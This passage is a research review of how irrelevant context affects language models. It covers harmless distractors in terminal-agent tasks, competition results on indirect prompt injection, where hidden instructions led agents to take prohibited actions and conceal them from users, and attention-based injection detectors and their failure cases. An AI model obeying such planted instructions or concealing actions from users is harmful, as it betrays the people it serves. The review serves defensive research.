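Written reasoning lowered the pass rates of Qwen3's dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, at sizes up to about 32 billion parameters. It raised the pass rates of all three mixture-of-experts models, which have 30, 80 and 235 billion parameters. Size alone can't explain the difference, because reasoning helped the 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and hurt dense models of similar size. Su and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of size and design for the largest models, because there are no equally large dense models to compare them with.

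### How far to trust the inverse scaling

The strict scoring makes the decline look steeper. If the five criteria were independent and equally hard, pass rates of 66% and 37.6% would mean meeting each criterion 92% and 82% of the time, respectively. The failure rate on each criterion would still rise from 8% to nearly 18%, so the scoring probably didn't create the trend.

GPT-4o's reliability as the judge is less certain. Su and colleagues checked 200 of its judgements by hand for each of several representative models, and describe the remaining disagreements as rare and mostly borderline. An error that affected all models equally would not produce a trend with model size, but the judge might flag more problems in larger models' responses because they are more elaborate.

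Some failures may also be defensible, since a human editor polishing a draft might reasonably act on a note asking for a shorter paragraph. The benchmark mixes some injection-like text into its measure of harmless distraction. Five remarks on the published list try to change the task itself or claim priority over other instructions, and Su and colleagues describe one of these as a classic element of prompt injection. If the remarks were drawn evenly, about a third of the documents would contain at least one of the five.

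The scaling result's biggest limitation is that it comes from one model family. Leading commercial models from other developers, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, generally did better, though none was fully robust. The decline could be due to how Alibaba trained its larger Qwen3 models. It could also be partly due to small models' limited abilities, since a model that doesn't understand a remark can't act on it.

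### Stray instructions in a terminal

*No More, No Less* (Mavali, Pape and colleagues, 2026) tested terminal agents, which complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. These agents often need instructions from project files, so they can't ignore everything they read. The researchers adapted 89 tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark by moving a detail from the user's request to somewhere the agent would normally look. They placed an unrelated instruction next to it. They then excluded six tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 could solve without the moved detail.

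In one task, the agent had to recover records from a damaged database. A useful note described the damage and gave the total number of records, while the distractor was a request to save the operating system's kernel version in a file. Claude Opus 4.7 ignored the distractor because the user hadn't asked for it. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro used the useful note but also saved the kernel version.

The table's third column shows how often an agent solved the altered task after seeing the missing detail, counting only tasks it could solve from the full instructions. The last column shows how often it saw the distractor and didn't act on it.

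| Model | Success on original tasks | Used the missing detail | Resisted the distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 85% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70% | 77% | 94% |
| GLM-5 | 53% | 66% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 75% | 12% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 51% | 66% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 45% | 63% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 64% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 38% | 57% | 34% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34% | 61% | 45% |
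| Qwen-3.6-35B | 31% | 72% | 52% |

Capability does not reliably predict resistance here. Across the ten models, the correlation between success on the original tasks and resistance is +0.22, but it becomes −0.46 when Claude Opus 4.7 is excluded.

The more closely a distractor fitted the task, the less often the models resisted it. MiniMax-M2.7 resisted 88% of distractors unrelated to the task, 68% of those that matched the general subject of the workspace, and 50% of those that also matched the specific task and its tools. Qwen-3.6-35B showed the same trend. Placing the useful note beside the distractor made these two models 9 to 19 percentage points more likely to act on the distractor. A test that uses only unrelated distractors would therefore overestimate how well an agent resists them in a real project.

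The declining resistance may partly be good judgement. Project files contain genuine house rules, and an instruction to keep a log looks more like a house rule when it mentions the right tools. Four reviewers checked that the distractors were unnecessary, but an agent that obeys one may be guessing that its user would want it to. A wrong guess also does little harm, because Mavali and colleagues designed the distractors not to interfere with the main task.

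The researchers also tried six defences against prompt injection, and all of them made agents follow fewer harmless distractors. This is some evidence that the two problems overlap, but the defences mostly worked by suppressing instructions in general. One cut GPT-5.4 mini's rate of following distractors from 65% to 3%, but it also removed the useful notes, so the model's success on the altered tasks fell from 36% to 1%. Another cut the distractor rate to 7% and kept task success at 33%, but didn't work as well with the other two models tested.

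### Detecting an attack from attention

If distraction and injection both draw attention away from the user's request, that shift might serve as a warning sign for both. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) found that during injection attacks, in certain attention heads, the last token of the prompt attended less to the user's instruction and more to the injected one. Attacks with higher success rates caused a larger shift.

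The detector first compares 30 harmless sentences with copies that include a simple planted command, and selects the attention heads whose attention best separates the two groups. In Llama 3 8B, these were only 0.3% of the heads. The detector then measures how much of those heads' attention goes to the user's instruction in a new prompt, and flags the prompt if too little does. This doesn't require an extra run of the model.

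Hung and colleagues report AUROC scores of 0.97 to 1.00 on two sets of short prompts, using five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

In *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, Kawasaki and Lee (2026) tested the same method on agents. They also built a classifier that weights each head separately and can use heads whose attention to the user's instruction rises during an attack. The table gives average AUROC across the same five models. "Same test" means the method learned from other examples in that test.

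| Test | Attention Tracker, synthetic training | Attention Tracker, same test | Classifier, synthetic training | Classifier, same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts (deepset) | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Multi-step agents (AgentDojo) | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Tool use (InjecAgent) | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Email assistant (LLMail-Inject) | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.89 |

Attention Tracker's original method performed close to chance on AgentDojo. The documents agents retrieve there are much longer than the short prompts, and the attention scores for attacks and harmless documents largely overlapped. In Qwen2 1.5B, about 42% of attention heads put more attention on the user's instruction during an attack, the opposite of what the method assumes. The classifier scored 0.94 when trained on AgentDojo, but only 0.62 to 0.65 when trained on other data.

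The AgentDojo result is uncertain because Kawasaki and Lee had only 51 examples. Even an AUROC of 0.94 may not be enough in practice. Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 10% of harmless documents. If one document in a thousand contains an attack, more than 99% of its warnings will be false. The method also needs access to a model's attention weights, which developers of closed models rarely provide.

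Both studies compared attacks with ordinary material, so they don't show whether attention shifts the same way for a harmless stray instruction. If it does, the detector would also flag harmless instructions, which would make it less useful as a security tool but would suggest that the two failures share a mechanism. As with other attention measures, the shift might also result from following the instruction rather than cause the model to follow it.

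### Attack success and capability

The best comparisons of prompt injection across developers come from public competitions, where people try to make agents do something harmful. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 participants attacked 22 models about 1.8 million times and succeeded more than 62,000 times. They got a model to take a prohibited action in 36.8% of sessions when they hid instructions in the material it was given, but in only 4.2% when they asked it directly. The two kinds of attack used different scenarios, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that models are much better at refusing a bad request from a user than at recognising one in their data.

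*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and didn't reveal this to the user in its final reply. Participants saw the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to cause, so attacks were easier than they usually are in the real world.

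Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their correlation with scores on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, was −0.31 (*p* = 0.3), so more capable models tended to be slightly harder to attack, but the pattern could be due to chance. With only 13 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.73 to +0.29, which is consistent with a fairly strong negative relationship or none.

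A model's developer seems to matter more than its capability for resisting prompt injection. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude 4.5 family, attacks succeeded less often against stronger models, at 1.3% for Haiku, 1.0% for Sonnet and 0.5% for Opus. Qwen3 showed the opposite trend with harmless remarks, though three models from one company are too few to establish a rule for prompt injection.

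Dziemian and colleagues also replayed 2,679 successful attacks against every model. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. Resistance to injection therefore looks somewhat like a single scale, because attacks that work on the strongest models also work on most weaker ones. The replayed attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

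These competition models date from 2025. Anthropic reported that the newer Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an external injection benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that ran the 2026 competition. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes it as the company's most robust model to date on that benchmark. According to the same card, Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, so resistance to planted instructions evidently doesn't guarantee caution about other misleading claims.

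A single success rate for prompt injection can be a poor summary even for one model, because the rate can vary with the environment, the number of attempts and the safeguards. VentureBeat reports, from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, that none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. With safeguards, at least one of 200 succeeded 57.1% of the time.

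If each attempt on the graphical interface had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 86% of the time. The observed rate was lower than that even after 200 attempts, so almost every attempt must have failed in some scenarios, while in others one succeeded quickly. An average over harmless distractors could hide the same kind of variation.

### Would one failure predict the other?

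The terminal study and the 2026 competition tested different models, so their results can be compared only roughly, by developer. Claude models came first in both. A Google model came last in both, with Gemini 3.1 Pro resisting only 12% of distractors in the terminal study. Results for the other developers were less consistent. GPT-5 was among the models that took the harmful action in only 1% to 3% of cases in the competition, yet GPT-5.5 followed 73% of the harmless distractors in the terminal study. Replayed attacks succeeded most often against Qwen3 VL, but Qwen-3.6-35B ranked second at resisting distractors. Changes between versions could explain some of these differences.

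Results for GPT-5.5 also show that a model can largely resist one kind of harmless text and still be distracted by another. Meaningless pseudo-words barely changed the model's average accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but it followed most stray instructions in the terminal. If distraction by any kind of harmless text predicts falling for prompt injection, that kind is most likely text that resembles instructions.

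A proper test would score the same models on both tasks with the same settings. A correlation of 0.5 between the two scores would reduce the typical error in predicting one from the other by only 13%, and halving the error would require a correlation of about 0.87. With 13 models, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.55 to be statistically significant. Models from the same developer share much of their training, so 13 models provide less evidence than 13 independent cases.

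The correlation would also have to add to what capability already predicts. If *D* is susceptibility to harmless distractors, *I* is susceptibility to injection and *A* is capability, the correlation that remains after allowing for capability is

(*r*(*D*,*I*) − *r*(*D*,*A*) × *r*(*I*,*A*)) / √((1 − *r*(*D*,*A*)²)(1 − *r*(*I*,*A*)²))

Suppose distraction (*D*) and susceptibility to injection (*I*) correlate at 0.5, and each correlates with capability at −0.7. Controlling for capability, the correlation between *D* and *I* falls to (0.5 − 0.49)/0.51, or about 0.02, so measuring distraction would add almost nothing to a prediction of injection based on capability. Capability was only weakly linked to attack success in the 2026 competition, so it is unlikely to explain nearly all of the correlation, but differences between developers could. A useful test would therefore also check whether distraction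 predicts injection among models from the same developer.

Targeted training could break even a strong correlation. For example, a model trained to recognise attacks by their harmful goals or familiar wording could refuse to leak a user's files but still follow a stray note's request to save the kernel version, because the request looks harmless. Training a model to check whether an instruction came from the user should help with both problems, and Claude Opus 4.7's reason for ignoring the kernel request suggests that it can make this check.

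Researchers could test this by training two copies of the same checkpoint, one against attacks and the other against harmless distractors, and then testing both copies on both problems. Su and colleagues have already trained Qwen3-8B against distractors, which is half of this experiment. If attacks on that model also succeeded less often after training, the two failures would probably share a cause. If attacks succeeded just as often, developers would have little reason to treat a low distraction score as evidence of security.

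## Does sensitivity to irrelevant context show which answers and models will fail?

An answer that changes when irrelevant text is added to the prompt is more likely to be wrong, but asking the same question several times exposes most of the same errors. The models that are least stable when meaningless text is added to one test also tend to be the least stable on other tests. There is little evidence that this sensitivity predicts how well a model performs under other kinds of change, such as reworded instructions.

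### Fragile questions differ between models

Zhang and colleagues found no sign that irrelevant text makes the same questions harder for every model, which would have let developers identify those questions once and watch them in each new model. For each pair of their eight models, they correlated the changes that pseudo-words caused on individual questions. The average correlation was 0.00 on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA. The worst-affected questions overlapped slightly more than chance would predict. Of the MMLU-Pro questions in the worst-affected tenth for at least one model in a pair, 9% were in that tenth for both, compared with about 5% by chance.

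Sampling noise can't explain the lack of correlation between models. When the researchers split each model's answers into random halves and measured the changes in each half, the two sets of changes correlated at 0.73 on average on MMLU-Pro. Each model therefore has its own reproducible set of fragile questions. They calculate that a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would have shown up as at least 0.22.

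Within a single model, different kinds of irrelevant text affect some of the same questions, but GPT-5.4's correlations of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA may be too high. The researchers probably compared all four kinds of text with the same 20 no-context answers, so if those answers happened to be unusually poor, all four kinds would look helpful. A rough calculation from the split-half results suggests that this could add about 0.08 to the correlation on MMLU-Pro and 0.2 on SimpleQA, which would be most of the SimpleQA figure. The smaller open model's correlation of 0.70 is clearer evidence of overlap because it has no sampling noise.

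### Uncertainty and the size of the change

Irrelevant text might mainly change answers that the model was already unsure about. To test this, Zhang and colleagues measured GPT-5.4's uncertainty on each question as

*u* = *s*(1 − *s*)

where *s* is its chance of answering correctly with nothing added. Uncertainty is highest when *s* is 50%. Across 1,690 questions from the four tests, it had a correlation of 0.66 with the square of the change in accuracy. However, the researchers had calculated both quantities from the same no-context answers, which inflates the correlation in two ways.

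Luck in the answers given without irrelevant text affects both the model's measured uncertainty and the measured change in accuracy when the text is added. Suppose the model is right 95% of the time with or without the text. If 17 of its 20 answers without the text happen to be right, its measured uncertainty is 0.13, and adding the text seems to raise its accuracy by 10 points. If all 20 are right, its measured uncertainty is zero, and adding the text seems to lower its accuracy by only 5 points. The batch with 17 right answers shows both more uncertainty and a larger change, even though the text has no effect.

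The other is that two batches of answers differ more by chance when the model is unsure. With 20 answers in each batch and no real effect, the expected squared difference is

*u*/20 + *u*/20 = *u*/10

This is proportional to uncertainty, so a correlation would appear even if irrelevant text never changed anything.

To remove both problems, the researchers divided the no-context answers into three groups and the answers with irrelevant text into two. They used one no-context group to measure uncertainty and the other four groups to make two independent estimates of the change, *d₁* and *d₂*. They replaced the squared change with the product *d₁d₂*. Chance errors in the two estimates are unrelated, so they cancel on average. With this method, the correlation fell to 0.21.

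The true correlation is probably stronger than 0.21, because small groups of answers give noisy estimates. Zhang and colleagues calculate that this method would produce a correlation of only about 0.43 even if the relationship were perfect. The relationship isn't just a result of uncertain questions having more room to change. The correlation was still 0.21 on the log-odds scale, while simulations that shifted every question's log-odds by the same amount produced correlations between −0.02 and 0.04.

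A developer could use uncertainty to choose which questions to rerun with a cleaner prompt, though this would miss many fragile answers and flag many stable ones. If the two answers differed, uncertainty wouldn't help the developer choose between them, because it had almost no correlation with whether irrelevant text helped or hurt. Ratings of the question's ambiguity by three other models didn't predict either the size or the direction of the change.

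### Detecting errors by changing the context

In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) used changes in context to detect wrong answers. They put a neutral sentence on the same broad topic before each question. For example, they put a remark about tourists at an ancient castle before a maths problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. They collected 30 answers to the original question and 30 to versions with added sentences, then measured the distance between the two sets. Their score, C3, is 1 minus this distance, so a high score means the answers barely changed.

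The table compares C3 with three other ways of estimating confidence: agreement among repeated answers to the same prompt, agreement across paraphrases, and the model's own stated confidence. The figures are AUROC scores, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, averaged over 16 models.

| Test | C3 | Repeated answers | Paraphrases | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (maths word problems) | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.532 |
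| FActScore (long factual answers) | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.496 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.528 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.490 |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.542 |
| MMLU high-school statistics | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.496 |

C3 had the highest AUROC on every test, but its average of 0.80 is only slightly above the 0.76 for repeated answers. On the statistics questions, C3 did much better than repeated answers for Mistral Medium 3 (0.75 against 0.63) but worse for four of the 16 models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 (0.55 against 0.60).

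The comparison may favour C3, which uses 60 answers per question. If the repeated-answers method used only the 30 answers to the original prompt, C3's extra answers could explain part of the difference. They probably don't explain much, since Wu and colleagues found that their estimates settled after about 20 answers.

It is also unclear how much of C3's success comes from sensitivity to context. Two batches of 30 answers will differ more by chance when the model is unsure, so C3 may partly measure ordinary uncertainty, as the raw correlation of 0.66 did. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to catch errors. To find out what the added sentences contribute, researchers could calculate the same distance between two batches of answers to the unchanged prompt and compare its AUROC with C3's.

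Agreement between answers can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) describes semantic entropy, a widely used measure that groups sampled answers by meaning and calculates

−Σ *pₖ* log *pₖ*

where *pₖ* is the share of answers in group *k*. If a model is asked which football team came second in a group and gives Liverpool eight times out of ten and Napoli twice, the entropy is 0.50. If it names Napoli all ten times, the entropy is zero, although Liverpool is the right answer. The paper notes that these consistent, confident errors remain hard to detect. Adding context sometimes dislodges them, but Wu and colleagues found questions that models kept getting wrong with or without it, including a cluster in the statistics test.

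Methods that use much less compute may work about as well as repeated sampling. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) measures the model's uncertainty at each token of a single answer and uses the whole distribution of these values, including the extremes, not just their average. Across eight question-answering tests and ten models, its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of methods that sample several answers. It needs access to token logits, which some commercial services don't provide.

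This kind of uncertainty measure may also detect distraction. *Lost in the Noise* gave models zero to ten hard negatives per question and found that the entropy of their output rose steadily as the number increased. A developer might therefore notice some of the effect of distractors from the original answer, without rerunning the model on a changed prompt.

### Detecting errors from an answer's sources

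Another approach is to check which parts of the input an answer draws on. An early example is the work of Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, who looked for statements that a document didn't support. For each attention head, they calculated

lookback ratio = *A*(context) / (*A*(context) + *A*(new))

where *A*(context) is the average attention to each token of the input, and *A*(new) is the average attention to each token the model has already written. They then trained a simple classifier on the ratios from all 1,024 heads of Llama 2 7B, using labels from GPT-4o.

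The classifier worked well when the researchers had already marked which passages to judge, with an AUROC of 0.91 on question answering and 0.89 on summaries. When they trained it on one task and tested it on the other, AUROC was still 0.82 to 0.85. But a detector that monitors a model as it writes has no marked passages. With arbitrary eight-token windows, AUROC fell to 0.66 on a new task, and to about 0.6 on a new task with the larger Llama 2 13B. More recent work such as *LEMON* (2026) uses these features to build attention-based monitors that also work on new models.

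The lookback ratio treats the whole input as one source, so it can't distinguish attention to the right passage from attention to a distractor. Chuang and colleagues designed it for inputs that contain the correct facts, where the main concern is that the model will neglect the input. In a prompt full of irrelevant material, a model could have a high ratio because it relied on the wrong passage.

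Methods that trace an answer to specific passages also have problems. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether these methods could tell if a claim came from retrieved passages or from the model's memory. They took a value, such as a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one in the passages, and asked the question again. The model had used the passages if it gave the false value and its memory if it repeated the original. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the share of claims from memory rose from 1.2% at 0.5 billion parameters to 13.3% at 14 billion.

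The researchers compared ten ways of detecting these claims. Leave-one-out attribution had an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.67, depending on the model. The best method compared the model's predictions with and without the passages at the disputed token, and averaged 0.79. Comparing them over the whole sentence gave about 0.7, probably because most of the other words would be the same wherever the value came from.

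Even 0.79 is too low to be much use in practice when few claims come from memory. If the scores for the two kinds of claim follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that caught half the claims from memory would also flag about 13% of the others. With 8% of claims coming from memory, as in the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, about three in four warnings would be false. A more basic problem, as Abbas and colleagues point out, is that their best method detects whether the model already knew a fact, not whether it used that knowledge. A model that knows a fact will predict it without the passage, even if it then copies the fact from the passage.

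In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) compare a model's internal states with and without the retrieved text. Their method detects signs that the material was in the model's training data, but they say it can't establish which source a particular answer used. Claims from memory can also be correct, so even perfect attribution wouldn't show whether an answer is right. For now, repeated sampling is a more practical way to flag wrong answers.

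### Backgrounds in image classifiers

Researchers have studied reliance on context for longer in image classifiers than in language models. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues cut objects out of photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. Some backgrounds came from the same class, such as a fish pasted onto the background of another fish photo, and others were random. They measured reliance as the gap in accuracy between the two. The table shows four of their models, identified by accuracy on ImageNet, the standard test. Guessing among the nine classes would be right 11% of the time.

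| ImageNet accuracy | Background only | Object on matching background | Object on random background | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67.9% | 15.7% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 |
| 77.2% | 11.9% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 11.9 |
| 77.6% | 17.8% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
| 80.0% | 20.6% | 85.4% | 77.6% | 7.8 |

More accurate models were generally better at guessing the object from the background alone, but misleading backgrounds reduced their accuracy less. A model can therefore get better at using context while depending on it less, so the two need separate measures.

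Average gaps also understated the worst case. In models the researchers trained themselves, the gap was 13 to 22 points, but 87.5% of objects had at least one background that made a model name the background's class instead of the object's.

Image backgrounds differ from most irrelevant text because they usually provide evidence about the object. Changing the water behind a fish doesn't change the correct label, but water does make a fish more likely. This may be why similarity has opposite effects in images and text. Text distractors usually do more harm when they are closer in meaning to the question, but *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) finds that object recognition declines steadily as the semantic distance between object and background grows.

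Any measure of reliance has to be judged against ordinary accuracy as a predictor of failure. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared image models on familiar data and on data from changed conditions, such as new satellite images and wildlife photographs. Accuracy on the familiar data strongly predicted accuracy on the new data across model designs, training-set sizes and training durations. The relationship was weaker for some artificial image corruptions and for classifying tissue samples.

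Reliance on context could still help distinguish models with similar accuracy. The two middle models in the table have almost the same ImageNet accuracy, but one has twice the gap of the other. This shows that they will perform differently when backgrounds change, which the gap measures directly, but not that the model with the larger gap would also do worse on blurred images or unusual camera angles.

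### Reliability of AI agents

Language-model agents face many kinds of change at once, and their reliability has improved more slowly than their accuracy. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA, a set of research tasks involving the web and files, and on 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Over that period, accuracy rose steadily on both, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA.

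They ran each task five times. If *pₜ* is the share of runs that succeed on task *t*, outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of

(2*pₜ* − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1. An agent with a 60% chance of succeeding on each task would score 0.04 given enough runs, though with five runs luck would raise this to about 0.23. Both agents have the same accuracy, but users can learn which tasks to give to the first.

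Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task, so their results vary more. A floor effect may also contribute, because an agent that fails a task every time gets a perfect consistency score on it.

The study measured robustness as accuracy after a change divided by accuracy before it, capped at 1. The changes were simulated tool failures, altered data formats and tool interfaces, and reworded instructions. Most models scored close to 1 on the first two, but scores for reworded instructions varied widely, especially on GAIA, so an agent that recovered well from a tool failure could still fail when its instructions were reworded.

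In this robustness score, as in average accuracy with irrelevant context, gains on some tasks can offset losses on others. The agents may therefore be less stable than their high scores suggest. A per-task measure like INS would test this.

### Does sensitivity carry over?

Sensitivity to one kind of irrelevant text seems to carry over between tasks. Across the eight models Zhang and colleagues tested, INS on MMLU-Pro has a correlation of 0.87 with INS on SimpleQA, even though MMLU-Pro tests mostly reasoning and SimpleQA tests recall of facts. The correlation is still 0.72 without Mistral-Large-3, which was very unstable on both. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro is a poor substitute because its correlation with INS on SimpleQA is only −0.17. Eight models are too few for a precise estimate, but this is the best evidence that sensitivity to irrelevant text is a model trait that accuracy doesn't measure.

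The result covers only one kind of disturbance, since both tests used the same kind of pseudo-words. Other evidence suggests that a model's brittleness depends on the kind of disturbance. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) expanded 100 maths problems into 4,473 tests with increasing amounts of disturbance, such as irrelevant context, paraphrases, formatting changes and conflicting instructions. The amount at which a model began to fail differed between kinds, so its limit for one kind can't be assumed to hold for the others.

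Golsefid tested only four models, too few to establish whether models that tolerate irrelevant context also tend to tolerate paraphrases. Rabanser and colleagues tested more models but didn't add irrelevant text, and on two of the three changes most of their models scored too close to the maximum for any measure to predict the differences between them. Until a study measures tolerance of both irrelevant context and paraphrases on the same large set of models, a developer who wants to know how an agent handles reworded requests should test that directly.

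## Can reliance on irrelevant context improve forecasts of capability?

There is no good evidence yet that reliance on irrelevant context improves forecasts of capability. Forecasters already use pretraining loss, benchmark scores and trends in the length of tasks models can complete, so a new measure would have to improve forecasts that already include these. It probably has the best chance of helping to predict which of several nearly identical training runs will acquire a skill. Developers could also use it now to check whether a new model is easier to distract than the last one.

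### The forecasts to beat

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token in a text, so lower is better. It is the logarithm of perplexity, and researchers also call it log-perplexity. Within a family of models it usually follows a scaling law such as

*L*(*C*) = *h* + *c*/*C*^γ

where *C* is the amount of computation used in training, *h* is a floor that more computation can't lower, and *c* and γ are constants. A developer can fit the constants to small, cheap runs and predict the loss of a large run before starting it.

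In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed loss as a shared measure of progress and published OpenAI's figures. On a fixed sample of the company's code, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing major new results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between about 0.70 and 0.68.

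Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed these figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Across 13 OpenAI models, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. If the new rate lasts a year, a forecast that extends the old trend from February will be off by about 0.13, more than the difference in log-perplexity between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

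In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI fixed long-standing problems with its pretraining and then scaled it up quickly. In that case, no measurement of the earlier models could have predicted the break, because the company's decisions caused it. Reliance on irrelevant context might help predict how a particular run will turn out, but not when a company will start a much better one.

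Loss can also forecast a model's strength only after pretraining, because it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, Kaplan (2026) writes for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Mowshowitz also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

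This leaves room for a measure that predicts how much a pretrained model will gain from later training. The little evidence on whether reliance on irrelevant context could do this is rather discouraging. Whether irrelevant text affected Gemma on a given question before post-training was almost unrelated to whether it did afterwards.

Forecasters can also predict difficult tasks from easier ones. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected common benchmark scores for 77 base models from 21 families. Three factors explained about 97% of the variation. The first, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, explained nearly 80% by itself, and the other two emphasised reasoning and programming. To predict the error rate *E* on a new task, they fitted

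log(*E*/(1 − *E*)) = α + β₁*S*₁ + β₂*S*₂ + β₃*S*₃

where *S*₁, *S*₂ and *S*₃ are a model's scores on the three factors. They fitted this kind of formula to weaker models and tested it on stronger ones, with a standard split of 47 and 30. It predicted performance on four tasks known for abrupt gains much better than training computation did. They also published their formulas in advance and later checked them against 20 newer models, again with accurate results.

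Reliance could enter this formula as a fourth predictor. None of the benchmarks deliberately adds irrelevant text, so the analysis could have missed reliance as a separate trait. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy on MMLU-Pro barely predicted instability on SimpleQA, which may be a sign that such a trait exists. But it might not be a useful predictor, because a model's response to random words could be stable and still be unrelated to how well its successor writes software.

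METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that it now doubles about every 3.6 months, growing roughly tenfold a year. METR's original estimate of the doubling time was seven months (*METR Time Horizons*). At that rate, the one-hour horizon of March 2025 would have grown to about 7 hours by November 2026. Public models reached up to 27 hours, although on newer tasks.

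Such rapid progress leaves little time to validate a new signal. During a nine-month study, time horizons will grow more than fivefold, so the results will describe models far behind the newest ones. A signal that takes several months to confirm may be no more useful than testing the next model when it comes out.

None of these forecasting methods measures the influence of irrelevant text. The main safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by 2025 don't use it to set their thresholds either. Those thresholds mostly concern dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make biological weapons.

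### Why sudden gains are hard to forecast

Loss can fall smoothly while accuracy on a particular test stays flat and then jumps. One reason is that accuracy on a multiple-choice test depends on the wrong options as well as the right one. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed the calculation of a score through its steps:

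1. Take the probability that the model gives the right option, out of everything it could write.
2. Divide this by the total probability of the listed options.
3. Count the answer as correct if the right option has the highest probability.

They compared the result of each step with training computation for each question, across five model families and twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a science test, the logarithm of the first probability correlated with computation above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. After the second step, 40% of questions had a correlation that high, and the third step weakened the relationship further.

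Suppose that between two checkpoints a model's probability for the right answer rises from 4% to 6%, while its probability for the only serious alternative rises from 2% to 9%. The right answer's share of the two combined falls from 67% to 40%, so the model now chooses the wrong answer. A forecaster who tracked only the right answer's probability would have expected an improvement.

Adding irrelevant text might improve forecasts by showing how easily the probabilities of wrong options change. If the options that respond most to context at an early checkpoint also shift most during later training, a forecaster could treat questions with such options as less certain. But the gap in probability between the right option and the most likely wrong one probably provides much of the same information, and measuring it requires no added text.

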